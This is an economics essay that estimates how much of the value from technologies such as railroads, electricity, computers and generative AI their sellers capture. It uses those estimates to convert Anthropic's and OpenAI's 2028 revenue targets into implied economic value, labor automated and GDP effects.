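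Crafts puts electric utilities' sales at 0.9% of output and electrical machinery makers' sales at 0.8%. The total of 1.7% is 11% of the accumulated gain. But 0.9% looks too low for the utilities by 1929, because Crafts also assigns 2.4% of national income to their capital alone, and the income from a company's capital can't exceed its sales. Using 2.4% as the minimum for utilities raises the ratio to about 21%. The accumulated gain leaves out the value households got from electric light beyond what they paid, and any productivity gains from reorganizing offices and shops. But growth accounting also exaggerates electricity's value by crediting it with everything its capital produced, as if the money invested in that capital would otherwise have gone unused.

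The same method works for computers. According to figures Crafts takes from the economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, information and communications technology added 0.68 percentage points a year to American labor productivity growth in 1974–90, 0.87 points in 1991–95 and 1.79 points in 1996–2001. These gains add up to roughly 23% of business output in 2001. Producers' sales were then 2.5% of output, or 11% of the gains. If we instead count the income that the equipment earned for the businesses using it, which was 6.3% of the total and is closer to what the equipment cost them each year, the ratio is 27%. Neither version includes free internet services such as search and email, so both leave out almost all of the internet's value to households.

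Both ratios depend on the date, because the gains from a new technology often arrive decades after people start paying for it. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, but *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts 2004) finds that steam added only 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points a year to British productivity growth before 1830. Its contribution peaked at 0.38 points a year in 1850–70, about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Steam power was expensive at first, and for a long time many users found water cheaper. In a typical Lancashire mill, a horsepower of steam cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. By 1870, after engineers had developed reliable high-pressure boilers, it cost £8.

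Electricity took about 40 years to have its main effect. David's explanation, quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, is that factories electrified slowly because owners could not profitably replace older plants that still worked. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* adds that electric lighting and motors did not reach 50% adoption until the 1920s. The big gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor and redesigned their factories accordingly. By Crafts's figures, nearly 60% of the thirty-year gain from electricity came in the last ten years. If sales had stayed at 1.7% of output, the capture rate would have been about 25% in 1919 and 11% in 1929.

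If AI follows this pattern, companies in 2028 will be paying partly for gains that come later. Dividing revenue by a long-run capture rate would then overstate the value AI creates in 2028, even if it gave an accurate estimate of the eventual benefits.

| Comparison | Capture rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| US rail freight in 1890, Fogel's saving | 57% | Ignores growth in other industries |
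| US railroads in 1890, Hornbeck and Rotemberg, same population | 50% | Omits passengers' time |
| US railroads in 1890, Hornbeck and Rotemberg, smaller population | 22% | Counts output that immigrants would have produced elsewhere |
| British railways around 1912, passenger savings only | 30% | Omits freight savings; assumes the same number of journeys at the old price |
| US electricity by 1929 | 11–21% | Omits household surplus; ignores other uses of the capital |
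| US computers and communications by 2001 | 11–27% | Omits most of the internet's value to households |

### What surveys and prices suggest about AI

The most direct evidence on AI comes from asking users what they would need to be paid to give it up. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,491 American users in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for one month for a sum chosen at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They used the share who accepted each amount to estimate a demand curve and calculate the average compensation required, which rose from $98 a month in 2025 to $124.50 in 2026. Multiplying these averages by the number of adult users and by twelve months gives an annual consumer surplus of $116 billion in 2025 and $172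 billion in 2026.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports a later survey that put the figure at $183 billion in July 2026. All of the increase since March came from new users, and the average value per user fell slightly.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate worldwide consumer revenue at $14.2 billion in 2025, based on a forecast that Gartner published in July of that year. Comparing this with the American surplus of $116 billion gives a capture rate of 11%, which should be an upper bound because much of the revenue came from other countries. An earlier comparison uses only American figures. In 2024, surplus was $97 billion and OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned about $7 billion in revenue from generative AI, according to an article by Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025).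 In a presentation, Collis calculates that consumers got about 93% of the gains, which implies a capture rate of 7%.

The 2026 paper calls its results consistent with Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep around 3% of the returns. This again compares a share of profits with a share of revenue, and the similarity is mostly a coincidence.

These estimates could be wrong in either direction. About 12% of respondents refused even $500, and the calculation counts nothing above that amount, so the true average may be higher. But the offers were hypothetical, and people usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The total also depends heavily on a minority of users who value AI highly. The median user wanted about $11 a month to give up AI in March 2026, and if everyone valued it at that amount, the annual surplus would be $16 billion instead of $172 billion. The average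 is the right basis for a total, but using it means that a few thousand more responses could change the result a lot.

The survey also asked about losing every AI tool at once, which resembles Fogel's comparison of railroads with wagons. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ significantly in how much they valued AI, and using several tools made no significant difference either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the average user may see the tools as close substitutes. If so, a single lab can't charge nearly as much as people would pay to keep AI as a whole.

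Consumers are a special case, since about three quarters of the respondents had no paid subscription. Businesses, which provide most of Anthropic's revenue, usually pay for each use, so their capture rate should be higher. No comparable survey of businesses exists, but we can roughly estimate their capture rate from how customers respond to prices.

Some forecasters multiply revenue by ten, which assumes that c is 10%. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt does this in an extrapolation of AI revenue. The assumption fits the consumer surveys well. For business revenue, one possible justification is that AI does a task for a tenth of what a person would charge. But at a tenth of the price, customers will order a lot of work that they would never have paid a person to do, which is the same problem Leunig identifies for railways.

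The size of this effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity people buy when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 0, customers would have bought all the same work at the human price, and AI is worth ten times its revenue. If it is −1, they spend the same amount whatever the price. A standard result then gives

V = R × (1 + ln 10) ≈ 3.3 × R

so c is 30%. At an elasticity of −2, c is 53%. The earlier finding that a 10% price cut led customers to use 12% to 18% more tokens corresponds to an elasticity between about −1.1 and −1.6, which implies a capture rate of 32% to 44%. This stretches evidence from small price cuts to a tenfold difference, and some of the extra use may have come from competitors' customers and not from new demand. It also misses the surplus on work that was worth more than a person's wage. So it probably overstates c, but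 it does suggest that a tenfold multiplier is too high for business use.

### A range for the 2028 targets

A capture rate between 10% and 50% is defensible for the labs' targets. The low end matches the consumer surveys and the lower estimates for electricity and computers, and the high end matches Hornbeck and Rotemberg's estimate for railroads with a fixed population. At these rates, Anthropic's $200 billion target implies $400 billion to $2 trillion of value. A 2% rate would require benefits much larger relative to sales than any of these comparisons found.

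For a central estimate, suppose $170 billion of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, at a capture rate of 35%, and $30 billion comes from consumers, at 10%. The total value would be about $790 billion, and the overall capture rate 25%. Some business revenue comes through applications such as Cursor, which keep part of what the final customer pays, so the lab's share of the value is lower. A rate of 20% is a reasonable working assumption, and at that rate Anthropic's revenue target implies a forecast of about $1 trillion in value.

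Competition would push the rate toward 10%. If several companies sell models that are about equally good, customers can demand prices close to the cost of running the models, which leaves more of the value with buyers. The rate would be closer to 50% if one lab stayed clearly ahead on the most valuable work, or if switching became expensive. A company that has tested its software with one model, connected it to its internal data and trained its staff to use it may accept a price increase, while a chatbot user can switch apps in minutes.

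If Nvidia or the cloud companies can charge high prices for scarce computing power, all the labs face higher costs and will probably raise their own prices. The labs' revenue then becomes a larger share of the value their models create, even though they keep little of that revenue. In early 2026, model developers kept only about a sixth of what customers spent. If that continued, a lab with a capture rate of 20% would keep about 3% of the value it created after paying for computing, and would still have to pay its staff out of that.

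## Converting a target into a share of human labor automated

Part of the $1 trillion of value that Anthropic's target implies would come from work that employers would otherwise have paid people to do. To estimate how much, let R be the lab's revenue, s the substitution share and p the price of AI relative to human labor. The wages replaced, L, are then

L = R × s ÷ p

Dividing L by the wage bill gives the share of human labor that the target implies AI will do.

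With R = $200 billion and s = 0.7, customers spend $140 billion on AI in place of people. That spending replaces $140 billion of wages if AI costs as much as people for the same work, and $700 billion if it costs a fifth as much.

The world wage bill is about $60 trillion, roughly half of world GDP, which Nolan (2026) puts at about $120 trillion in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*. That may be a little low, because the International Labour Organization's estimates of labor's share, which count the earnings of the self-employed, have been slightly above 50% in recent years. The wage bill will also grow before 2028, perhaps by 10%, which would reduce each percentage below by about a tenth.

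| Relative price (p) | Wages replaced (L) | Share of world wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $140 billion | 0.23% |
| 0.2 | $700 billion | 1.2% |
| 0.05 | $2.8 trillion | 4.7% |

Cheaper AI implies a higher share of labor automated, because the revenue target is fixed and the lab must sell more work to reach it. Suppose an hour of the relevant human work costs $50. At p = 1, $140 billion buys 2.8 billion hours, or 1.4 million full-time years. At p = 0.05, AI does an hour's worth of work for $2.50, and the same money buys 28 million full-time years. A lab that expects to charge the lower price is therefore making a bolder forecast than one with the same target and the higher price, because it has to find twenty times as much work that its models can do and that customers will hand over.

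Those 28 million full-time years equal the work of less than 1% of the world's workers but account for 4.7% of its wages, because someone who costs $50 an hour is paid far more than average.

### Choosing the substitution share

A lab's product mix gives a first idea of s. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, usage-based sales made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 and subscriptions the other 21%. Customers who each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months provided 74% of revenue in that period. Anthropic also sells no advertising (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). Advertising revenue would have a substitution share close to zero.

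Anthropic seems to expect a similar mix in 2028. Its November 2025 plan projected that over 80% of that year's revenue would come from API access and related business products, The Decoder reports. An analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* also estimates that enterprise customers provide roughly 80% of revenue. The split between usage and subscriptions has been harder to predict. In mid-2025, The Information reported that Anthropic projected $15 billion from Claude enterprise subscriptions alone in 2027. Subscriptions of every kind brought in $6.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $26.3 billion from usage.

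Coding tools are an important part of this business, but their exact share is unclear. PitchBook put annual recurring revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, at $2.5 billion and growing. That figure excludes revenue from developers who use Claude through other companies' coding tools, such as Cursor.

Product categories don't show whether customers use AI in place of people or to help them. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, offers some evidence by sorting conversations into automation, where Claude does the task by itself, and augmentation, where a person stays involved. The blog post *30x in 15 Months* summarizes five of these reports, from January 2025 to April 2026. Automation made up 41% to 49% of use on Claude.ai, Anthropic's own website, with no steady trend. On the API it was about 75%. A narrower category called directive automation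 rose from 27% in December 2024 to 39% in February 2026.

Applying the API figure to usage-based revenue and a middling 45% to subscriptions gives

s ≈ 0.79 × 0.75 + 0.21 × 0.45 ≈ 0.69

This is one justification for s = 0.7, but it treats delegated work as replaced labor. A company that has Claude read every customer review overnight has delegated the task completely, but it may never have considered paying someone to do it. Conversely, assisted work can replace labor. If a lawyer drafts contracts twice as fast with Claude, the firm may hire one fewer junior lawyer.

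Another problem is that the index counts conversations and requests rather than dollars, and a long coding task can cost a thousand times as much as a short question. Sacra also notes that Anthropic's enterprise plans charge for usage at API rates on top of a fee for each seat. Some of the 79% therefore comes from employees working alongside Claude, and the 75% is probably too high for them.

I expect new work to cause the largest of these errors, so 0.7 is more likely to be too high than too low. A range of 0.4 to 0.7 seems reasonable for Anthropic.

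OpenAI's substitution share should be lower. Its revenue in 2028 might be about $150 billion, with roughly $65 billion from businesses, $60 billion from consumer subscriptions and $25 billion from advertising. If s is 0.7 for businesses, 0.2 for consumers and zero for advertising, the revenue-weighted average is about 0.4. The 0.2 is a guess that allows for freelancers and employees who pay for their own subscriptions and for people who ask ChatGPT instead of hiring a tutor or an accountant.

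The average depends on which products OpenAI's growth comes from. In April 2025, The Information reported a revenue forecast of $129 billion for 2029 and attributed the growth to agents and new products. Battelle (2025) replied, in *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!*, that OpenAI could reach that figure only by selling advertising. The same revenue would imply much more automation if it came from agents than from ads.

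### Choosing the relative price

The most direct measurement of p comes from companies that cut their spending on freelancers. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses data on thousands of firms from 2021 to 2025. The data come from Ramp, the expense management company where Stevens works. All the firms had bought work through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The paper compares how spending changed after the release at firms that had relied heavily on freelancers and at firms that had hardly used them.

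By the third quarter of 2025, the share of spending that went to freelance marketplaces had fallen by 15 percentage points more in the most exposed quartile of firms than in the least exposed, and the share that went to OpenAI and Anthropic had risen by 0.8 points more. Stevens estimates that the most exposed quartile added $0.03 of AI spending for every $1 it cut from freelancers, while the next most exposed quartile added $0.30. Stevens thinks the true figure probably lies between the two, which would put p between 0.03 and 0.30.

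The lower figure is unreliable. Dividing 0.8 by 15 gives about $0.05, and Stevens also describes the saving as 20- to 25-fold, which implies $0.04 to $0.05. Stevens ranked firms by their freelance spending in a single quarter of 2022, and firms with unusually high spending in one quarter would tend to spend less later even without AI. Attributing that decline to AI makes AI look cheaper than it is. The data also leave out AI bought from Google or Microsoft and the engineers that firms hired to make AI work, which has the same effect. However, some of the extra AI spending probably paid for things freelancers had never done, which would make AI look more expensive than it is.

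Marketplace freelancers are also a special case because, as Stevens notes, their tasks are well suited to automation. These tasks usually come with a written brief and a clear end product, while much of an employee's work has neither.

For other kinds of work, we can build p up from the cost of a task. Let a be the price of one AI attempt, w the cost of having a person do the task, q the chance that the attempt is good enough to use, and h the cost of the time people spend giving instructions and checking the result. On average, each attempt saves q × w of human labor and uses up h, so

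p = a ÷ (q × w − h)

The formula is the same whether staff keep retrying after a failure or give up and do the task themselves.

A coding agent working alone typically uses 4.2 million tokens on a task. Sacra lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. If 4 million of the tokens are input, the attempt costs $20, or less with Anthropic's discount for reused input. If an engineer would take four hours at $100 an hour, the same task would cost $400 in labor, so the relative price is 0.05.

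Now suppose that 70% of attempts succeed and that an engineer spends an hour checking each one. An attempt saves $280 of labor on average, but checking it uses $100 of labor, so the net saving is $180. With $20 spent on tokens, p is 20 ÷ 180, or 0.11. With two hours of checking, p rises to 0.25. With 2.8 hours, the company saves no labor and still spends the $20. The price of tokens is the same in all these cases, so token prices alone are a poor guide to p.

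Measured time savings vary about as much. *30x in 15 Months* cites a November 2025 Anthropic study of 100,000 conversations, in which the median task would have cost $54 in human labor and took 81% less time with Claude, saving about $44. Controlled academic studies found time savings of 14% to 56%, which would be worth $8 to $30 on the same task. Assuming the AI cost $2, p would be about 0.05 with Anthropic's figure and between 0.07 and 0.26 with the academic ones. The academic range is probably closer to ordinary use, because Anthropic's figure may leave out much of the time people spend checking and correcting answers.

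So 0.1 to 0.3 seems a sensible range for the average relative price, with 0.05 possible where checking is quick. With that range and s between 0.4 and 0.7, Anthropic's target implies replacing labor worth roughly 0.4% to 2.3% of the world's wages. A relative price of 0.2 also fits the working capture rate of 20%, but at 0.05 AI would replace $2.8 trillion of labor and Anthropic would capture at most 7% of the value it created.

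### The combined target and knowledge workers in rich countries

The two labs' combined revenue target for 2028 is about $350 billion. If s is 0.7 for Anthropic's $200 billion and 0.4 for OpenAI's $150 billion, about $200 billion of the combined revenue would pay for work that AI does in place of people. Using 0.7 for both labs would raise that amount to $245 billion, but it would count a good deal of revenue from advertising and homework help as payment for automated labor.

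The world wage bill also includes the pay of farmers, nurses, builders and drivers, whose work chatbots and coding agents mostly can't do. The wages of knowledge workers in rich countries are a more natural comparison. Rich countries produce about $70 trillion of output a year, a little under 60% of the world total. If workers receive 55% of that, and knowledge workers earn half of all pay, knowledge workers' wages come to about $19 trillion. Both shares are rough, so the table rounds this to $20 trillion.

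| Relative price | Anthropic, share of world wages | Both labs, share of world wages | Anthropic, share of rich-country knowledge wages | Both labs, share of rich-country knowledge wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23% | 0.33% | 0.7% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.5% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 4.7% | 6.7% | 14% | 20% |

The last two columns assume that this group did all the replaced work. Call center staff in Manila or programmers in Bengaluru will have done some of it, so these percentages are upper limits for the chosen s and p.

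Anthropic uses a larger denominator. Its prospectus values the world's knowledge work in 2025 at more than $40 trillion, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. That would be two thirds of all pay worldwide, so the figure probably measures something broader than wages. Dividing by $40 trillion would halve the percentages in the last two columns.

At p = 0.2, the combined target implies that AI would do about one in every twenty paid hours of knowledge work in rich countries. That would be a big change within six years of ChatGPT's release, but AI would still be far from doing most office work.

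### Where the conversion goes wrong

The most serious mistake is to treat s and p as independent, because cheaper AI also attracts work that customers would never have paid a person to do. Suppose demand has a constant price elasticity of size e. If the price falls from the human level to a fraction p of it, only p^e of the resulting work is work that customers would have bought at the human price. The substitution share therefore can't be larger than

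s = p^e

With e = 0.5 and p = 0.05, s is at most 0.22, and Anthropic's target implies replacing about 1.5% of world wages, not 4.7%. With e = 1, s equals p, and the wages replaced equal the lab's revenue at any price. Revenue of $200 billion would then replace 0.33% of world wages. Keeping s at 0.7 while p falls to 0.05 assumes e is only about 0.12, which means a 10% price cut would raise use by little more than 1%.

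Token use rose enough after recent price cuts to suggest an elasticity above 1, which would push the share below 0.33%, but those cuts were small. Companies have also given AI only a little of the work they already pay for, so much of the growth in the next few years could come from that work. Still, 4.7% is better treated as an upper limit than as one of three equally likely outcomes.

Checking a single occupation supports the same conclusion. Suppose the world has 30 million software developers who earn an average of $50,000 a year, for a total wage bill of $1.5 trillion. If half of Anthropic's $140 billion of substituting revenue came from coding, then at p = 0.05 its AI would replace $1.4 trillion of developers' work, or nearly all of it. Customers are much more likely to commission huge amounts of software that nobody would have written otherwise.

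AI can also replace other products. If a company cancels a $1 million software license because Claude can do the same job, Anthropic gains revenue, but the company hasn't directly replaced any labor. The same is true when Anthropic takes a customer from OpenAI. If 15% of the revenue counted as replacing labor replaced software instead, s would fall from 0.7 to about 0.6. This error could grow, because the labs' targets are large compared with existing software budgets.

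Many headlines confuse tasks with jobs. If AI does a tenth of the work of ten accountants, it has replaced one accountant's wages in the formula, but the firm may keep all ten and have them take on more clients. ProMarket cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's mistaken 2016 prediction that training new radiologists should stop immediately. It also discusses a case in which AI use raises output by 10% and the wage bill by 4.8%, so labor's share of output falls even though total pay rises. L measures the work that AI takes over, before counting any new work that people do as a result. Stevens similarly notes that the freelancer study could be consistent with rising demand for labor overall.

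The formula requires the 2028 value of p, and prices will also change before then. Sacra reports that Anthropic estimated price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the average price cut was about 3.4%. If prices kept falling at that pace for seven quarters, they would be 21% lower, and the same revenue would imply 27% more work. If human wages also rose, p would fall further.

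A lower price per token does not always mean a lower price per task, because agents use more tokens and customers often switch to more expensive models. Sellers may also change what they charge for. Semafor describes a move toward outcome-based pricing, in which an AI company takes a share of the money it makes or saves for its customer. If a company sells an agent that resolves insurance claims for 40% of what the insurer used to pay its staff for the same work, p is 0.4 regardless of the token price. Competition would probably limit such prices wherever several models can do the job.

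Lower prices could either raise or lower the labs' revenue. In the traditional model that Haver Analytics describes, firms respond to cheaper capital by using proportionately more of it, so the split of payments between capital and labor stays the same. In some occupations, however, AI agents are near-perfect substitutes for workers, so firms would increase their use of AI more than proportionately, and AI's share of payments would rise as its price fell. A lab could then cut prices and still meet its target, but it would have to automate much more work.

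### Testing a published estimate

*30x in 15 Months* attempts this conversion for OpenAI and Anthropic together. It starts from their combined run rate of $69 billion in May 2026, assumes that 40% of it replaces labor, multiplies by 12, and divides by an average wage of $100,000:

$69 billion × 0.4 × 12 ÷ $100,000 ≈ 3.3 million jobs

The post's capture multiplier of 12 is 1 ÷ p, so the post assumes a relative price of about 0.08. The wages replaced come to $331 billion, or 0.55% of the world wage bill. The arithmetic is right, and the method is the formula above plus a final step that converts wages into jobs.

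The multiplier is the weakest part of the conversion. Stevens's two estimates correspond to $33 and $3.30 of freelance spending for each dollar of AI spending. The post reduces these by 30% to 50% because marketplaces keep some of what clients pay and displaced freelancers find other work. This gives a range of 2 to 23, with 12 near the middle.

Averaging the prices instead of the multipliers lowers the estimate from 3.3 million jobs to 1 million. The midpoint of $0.03 and $0.30 is $0.165, which gives a multiplier of about 6, or 3.6 after a 40% reduction. Averaging multipliers is correct if both kinds of firm spend the same amount on AI, while averaging prices is correct if both replace the same amount of labor. Stevens's results don't show which assumption is closer to the truth, so the data support 1 million about as well as 3.3 million.

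The post says it got its "conservative" multiplier of 3 by discounting Stevens's lower estimate of 3.3, but a 40% discount would give about 2. The allowance for freelancers who find new work also doesn't belong in this calculation, because AI has taken over their old work regardless of what they do next.

A substitution share of 0.4 looks reasonable. The product mix would suggest nearly 0.6 for the two labs together, but the lower number allows for some of the AI's work being new rather than a replacement for human labor. However, the post also applies evidence about Claude to OpenAI, which has many more consumer users than Anthropic.

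The post then compares its answer with American labor statistics and finds about 2.4 million missing job-equivalents. This only weakly supports the answer, because half of that total comes from assuming that AI caused half of a recent fall in labor's share of income, then dividing the resulting $120 billion by $100,000 per job. The $120 billion is pay that employed workers did not receive, and it may not correspond to any work that AI did.

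The number of jobs also depends heavily on how much the displaced workers cost. The post estimates that 30% to 40% of the displacement happens outside the United States, but it assumes every worker costs $100,000 a year. If 35% of the replaced wages belonged to workers abroad who cost $20,000 a year, the same $331 billion would represent about 8 million jobs. The share of world wages would still be 0.55%, so it is a better basis for comparing revenue targets than a count of jobs.

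## Comparing the targets with economists' productivity projections

Forecasting economic growth requires more than the share of labor that AI takes over. Economists have projected AI's effect on output in several ways, mostly for the United States, and most of these economists have no stake in the labs' revenue. To compare their projections with the targets, we first need to know how AI sales are counted in GDP.

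### How AI sales enter GDP

AI sales to businesses raise GDP only through what the buyers produce with the AI, because GDP counts each firm's value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other firms. Suppose an accounting firm pays $1 million for AI and, with the same staff, prepares an extra $1.5 million of tax returns for households. The lab and its suppliers add $1 million of value and the accounting firm adds $0.5 million, so GDP rises by $1.5 million, the price of the extra tax returns. If the AI is useless, the accounting firm's value added falls by $1 million, which offsets the value added by the lab and its suppliers, and GDP stays the same.

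Now suppose the firm pays $1 million for AI, lays off staff who cost $3 million, and prepares the same number of returns. Its profits rise by $2 million, but GDP does not change until the former employees produce something elsewhere.

Consumer purchases, such as a household's ChatGPT subscription, count directly toward GDP as final spending. GDP includes only the price, so it leaves out the benefit users get beyond what they pay and nearly all the value of free use. Sales by American labs to foreign customers count as US exports, while any productivity gain appears in the customer's country. New data centers count as investment when companies build them, so a construction boom can raise GDP before anyone knows whether the AI is useful.

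The two labs' combined $350 billion for 2028 might consist of $235 billion from businesses, $90 billion from consumer subscriptions and $25 billion from advertising. If half of each comes from the United States (a guess), American businesses would pay the labs about $118 billion. Unless these customers are mistaken, they must gain at least that much before subtracting what they pay. Their net gain could therefore be as low as zero, and its actual size depends on the capture rate. The table compares the net gain with a US economy of $32.5 trillion. The last column assumes the two labs have 60% of the market and other sellers' revenue has the same mix.

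| Capture rate on business sales | Value to US businesses | Gain after paying the two labs | Share of US GDP | Share of US GDP, all AI sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $235 billion | $118 billion | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 35% | $336 billion | $218 billion | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| 20% | $588 billion | $470 billion | 1.4% | 2.4% |

A buyer can benefit from AI without increasing the economy's output. A firm that uses AI to write better sales pitches may only take clients from a competitor. An employee who finishes a report in half the time may go home early, which is a real benefit but does not raise GDP. So the economy's measured gain could be smaller than the table implies, even if every customer is satisfied.

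### How the task-based projections work

Most of the projections use a method from the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. He circulated his estimate as a working paper in 2024, and the published version is Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. It relies on Hulten's theorem, a result in economics which implies that a small cost saving raises an economy's productivity in proportion to the share of the economy it affects. In practice, this means multiplying four numbers:

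TFP gain = share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks where AI is worth using × labor cost saving × labor's share of the cost

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. In a $32.5 trillion economy, that would add about $215 billion a year to output by the tenth year.

The same formula gives very different answers with other inputs. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) estimates a gain of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times as much. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) gives the estimate of the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, and adds a schedule for how quickly firms adopt AI.

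| Input | Acemoglu | Arnon | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of exposed tasks where AI is worth using | 23% | 23%, rising over time | 50% |
| Labor cost saving | 27% | 25%, rising to 40% | 40% |

Exposure causes the largest part of the gap. Replacing Acemoglu's inputs with Aghion and Bunel's multiplies the result by 3 for exposure, 2.2 for the share worth automating, and 1.5 for the cost saving. Acemoglu and Arnon estimate exposure differently even though they use the same ratings of what AI can do, from a study by Eloundou and colleagues. Arnon explains that the raters placed many tasks in a category where AI could do 50% to 90% of the work. They gave this category a score of 0.5, which Acemoglu read as 50% of the work, so he left those tasks out. Arnon counts them at 70%, and his reading is closer to the raters' definition.

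The 23% in the second row comes from a study of computer vision, which estimated the share of exposed tasks that American firms could profitably automate at the costs of the time. As Aghion and Bunel point out, using it for a ten-year projection assumes that AI doesn't get cheaper in that time. In the study's own scenarios, the share reaches about 50% after ten years if costs fall around 22% a year, and about 80% if they halve every year.

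Recent prices have fallen faster than that. *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (Nolan, 2026) reports Ramp data showing that the average cost of a million tokens fell 41% between March and about August 2026, from $1.15 to $0.68. Part of the drop came from customers choosing cheaper models, and the cost of a finished task probably fell less. Still, a fixed 23% now looks much too pessimistic.

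Economists also disagree about the saving per task. *AI Economics* (2026) contrasts Acemoglu's result, about 0.06 points a year, with the 0.7 to 1.8 points that Anthropic estimated from Claude usage within the same framework. Anthropic's study of conversations put the time saving at about 80%, while the other projections use 25% to 40% from controlled trials, which are probably the better guide.

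### The projections in dollars

*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) summarizes Goldman Sachs's 2023 estimate that generative AI could raise US labor productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. But those ten years begin only after widespread adoption. Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023) reports that in October 2023 Goldman forecast that AI would add just 0.1 points to US GDP growth in 2027, rising to 0.4 points in 2034.

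The OECD, a research and policy organization of mostly rich countries, has published several estimates of how much AI could add to annual productivity growth. *Miracle or Myth?* put the gain at 0.25 to 0.6 points for TFP, or 0.4 to 0.9 points for labor productivity. A later study of the G7 economies estimated a labor productivity gain of 0.4 to 1.3 points in highly exposed countries such as the United States, depending on how fast firms adopt AI (summarized in SUERF's *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*). Most recently, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) modeled 65 American industries and estimated a TFP gain of up to 0.9 points.

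The US Congressional Budget Office expects much less. Its February 2026 outlook projects that AI will add 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget?*.

The next table converts annual rates into dollars by adding them up from 2024, or from 2026 for the two newest projections. It fills in missing years with straight lines and uses a US economy of $32.5 trillion in 2028 and $33.5 trillion in 2030.

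| Projection | Effect on annual growth, percentage points | Gain in 2028 | Gain in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 0.1 (TFP) | $65 billion | $135 billion |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 timing | 0.1 in 2027, 0.4 in 2034 (GDP) | $80 billion | $220 billion |
| Acemoglu | 0.07 (TFP) | $85 billion | $135 billion |
| Arnon | 0.01 in 2025, 0.18 in 2030 (TFP) | $90 billion | $200 billion |
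| *Miracle or Myth?* | 0.25–0.6 (TFP) | $325–780 billion | $500 billion–1.2 trillion |
| Filippucci and colleagues | Up to 0.9 (TFP) | Up to $585 billion | Up to $1.2 trillion |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 (TFP) | $885 billion | $1.4 trillion |

With its own timing, Goldman's estimate is in the low group with Acemoglu's until 2030, despite its reputation for optimism. Penn Wharton's estimate is also in that group, mainly because Arnon expects AI adoption to take as long as it did for personal computers and cloud services. In his estimate, AI's annual contribution doesn't peak until 2032.

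Aghion and Bunel make a second estimate by comparing AI with earlier technologies. Annual productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points during Europe's electricity boom in the 1920s and by 0.8 points during America's computer boom after 1995. Similar increases from 2024 onward would produce gains of $1 trillion to $1.7 trillion in 2028. This estimate seems weaker than their task-based one because it assumes a boom of that size has already begun. The economist Jonathan Haskel uses growth accounting to estimate that AI could add up to 1 percentage point a year to American labor productivity growth, but this is a long-run contribution (MS2Discovery's *Distinguished Visiting Speaker AI as an Innovation*).

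### Which projections fit the targets

To compare these gains with the labs' revenue, we need to know whether they are measured before or after subtracting what customers spend on AI. GDP and labor productivity largely measure gains before subtracting that spending, because they include the income of the labs, cloud companies and data center owners. TFP should measure gains after subtracting it, because TFP accounts for the cost of every input. But the task-based estimates take their savings from trials that recorded how much faster people worked, without subtracting the price of the tool. That omission hardly mattered for a chatbot costing $20 a month, but it matters a lot if businesses spend hundreds of billions of dollars on agents.

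The high group is compatible with the targets. At a capture rate of 35%, the labs' American business customers would gain $218 billion in 2028 after paying their AI bills, or $363 billion if we include customers of other AI sellers. Both amounts are within or below the OECD's first range and well below Aghion and Bunel's estimate.

The low group of projections is hard to reconcile with the labs' targets. If Acemoglu's $85 billion for 2028 is the saving before subtracting the cost of AI, it is less than the $118 billion that American businesses would pay the two labs, so the average customer would lose money. If it is the saving after subtracting that cost, the labs would have to capture about 58% of the value they create, which is more than the historical comparisons and price data support. The Congressional Budget Office, Goldman and Penn Wharton figures lead to nearly the same result. The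 targets and these projections can both be right only if customers are overpaying, much of their gain comes at competitors' expense, or much of the benefit does not show up in GDP.

Faster adoption would remove most of the conflict. At Acemoglu's estimate of the saving per task, a gain of 0.7% requires firms to use AI for tasks that make up about 4.4% of GDP. He projects that share will reach 4.6%, but only after ten years. Meeting the targets would therefore require roughly his full decade of adoption by 2028, but no larger saving on each task.

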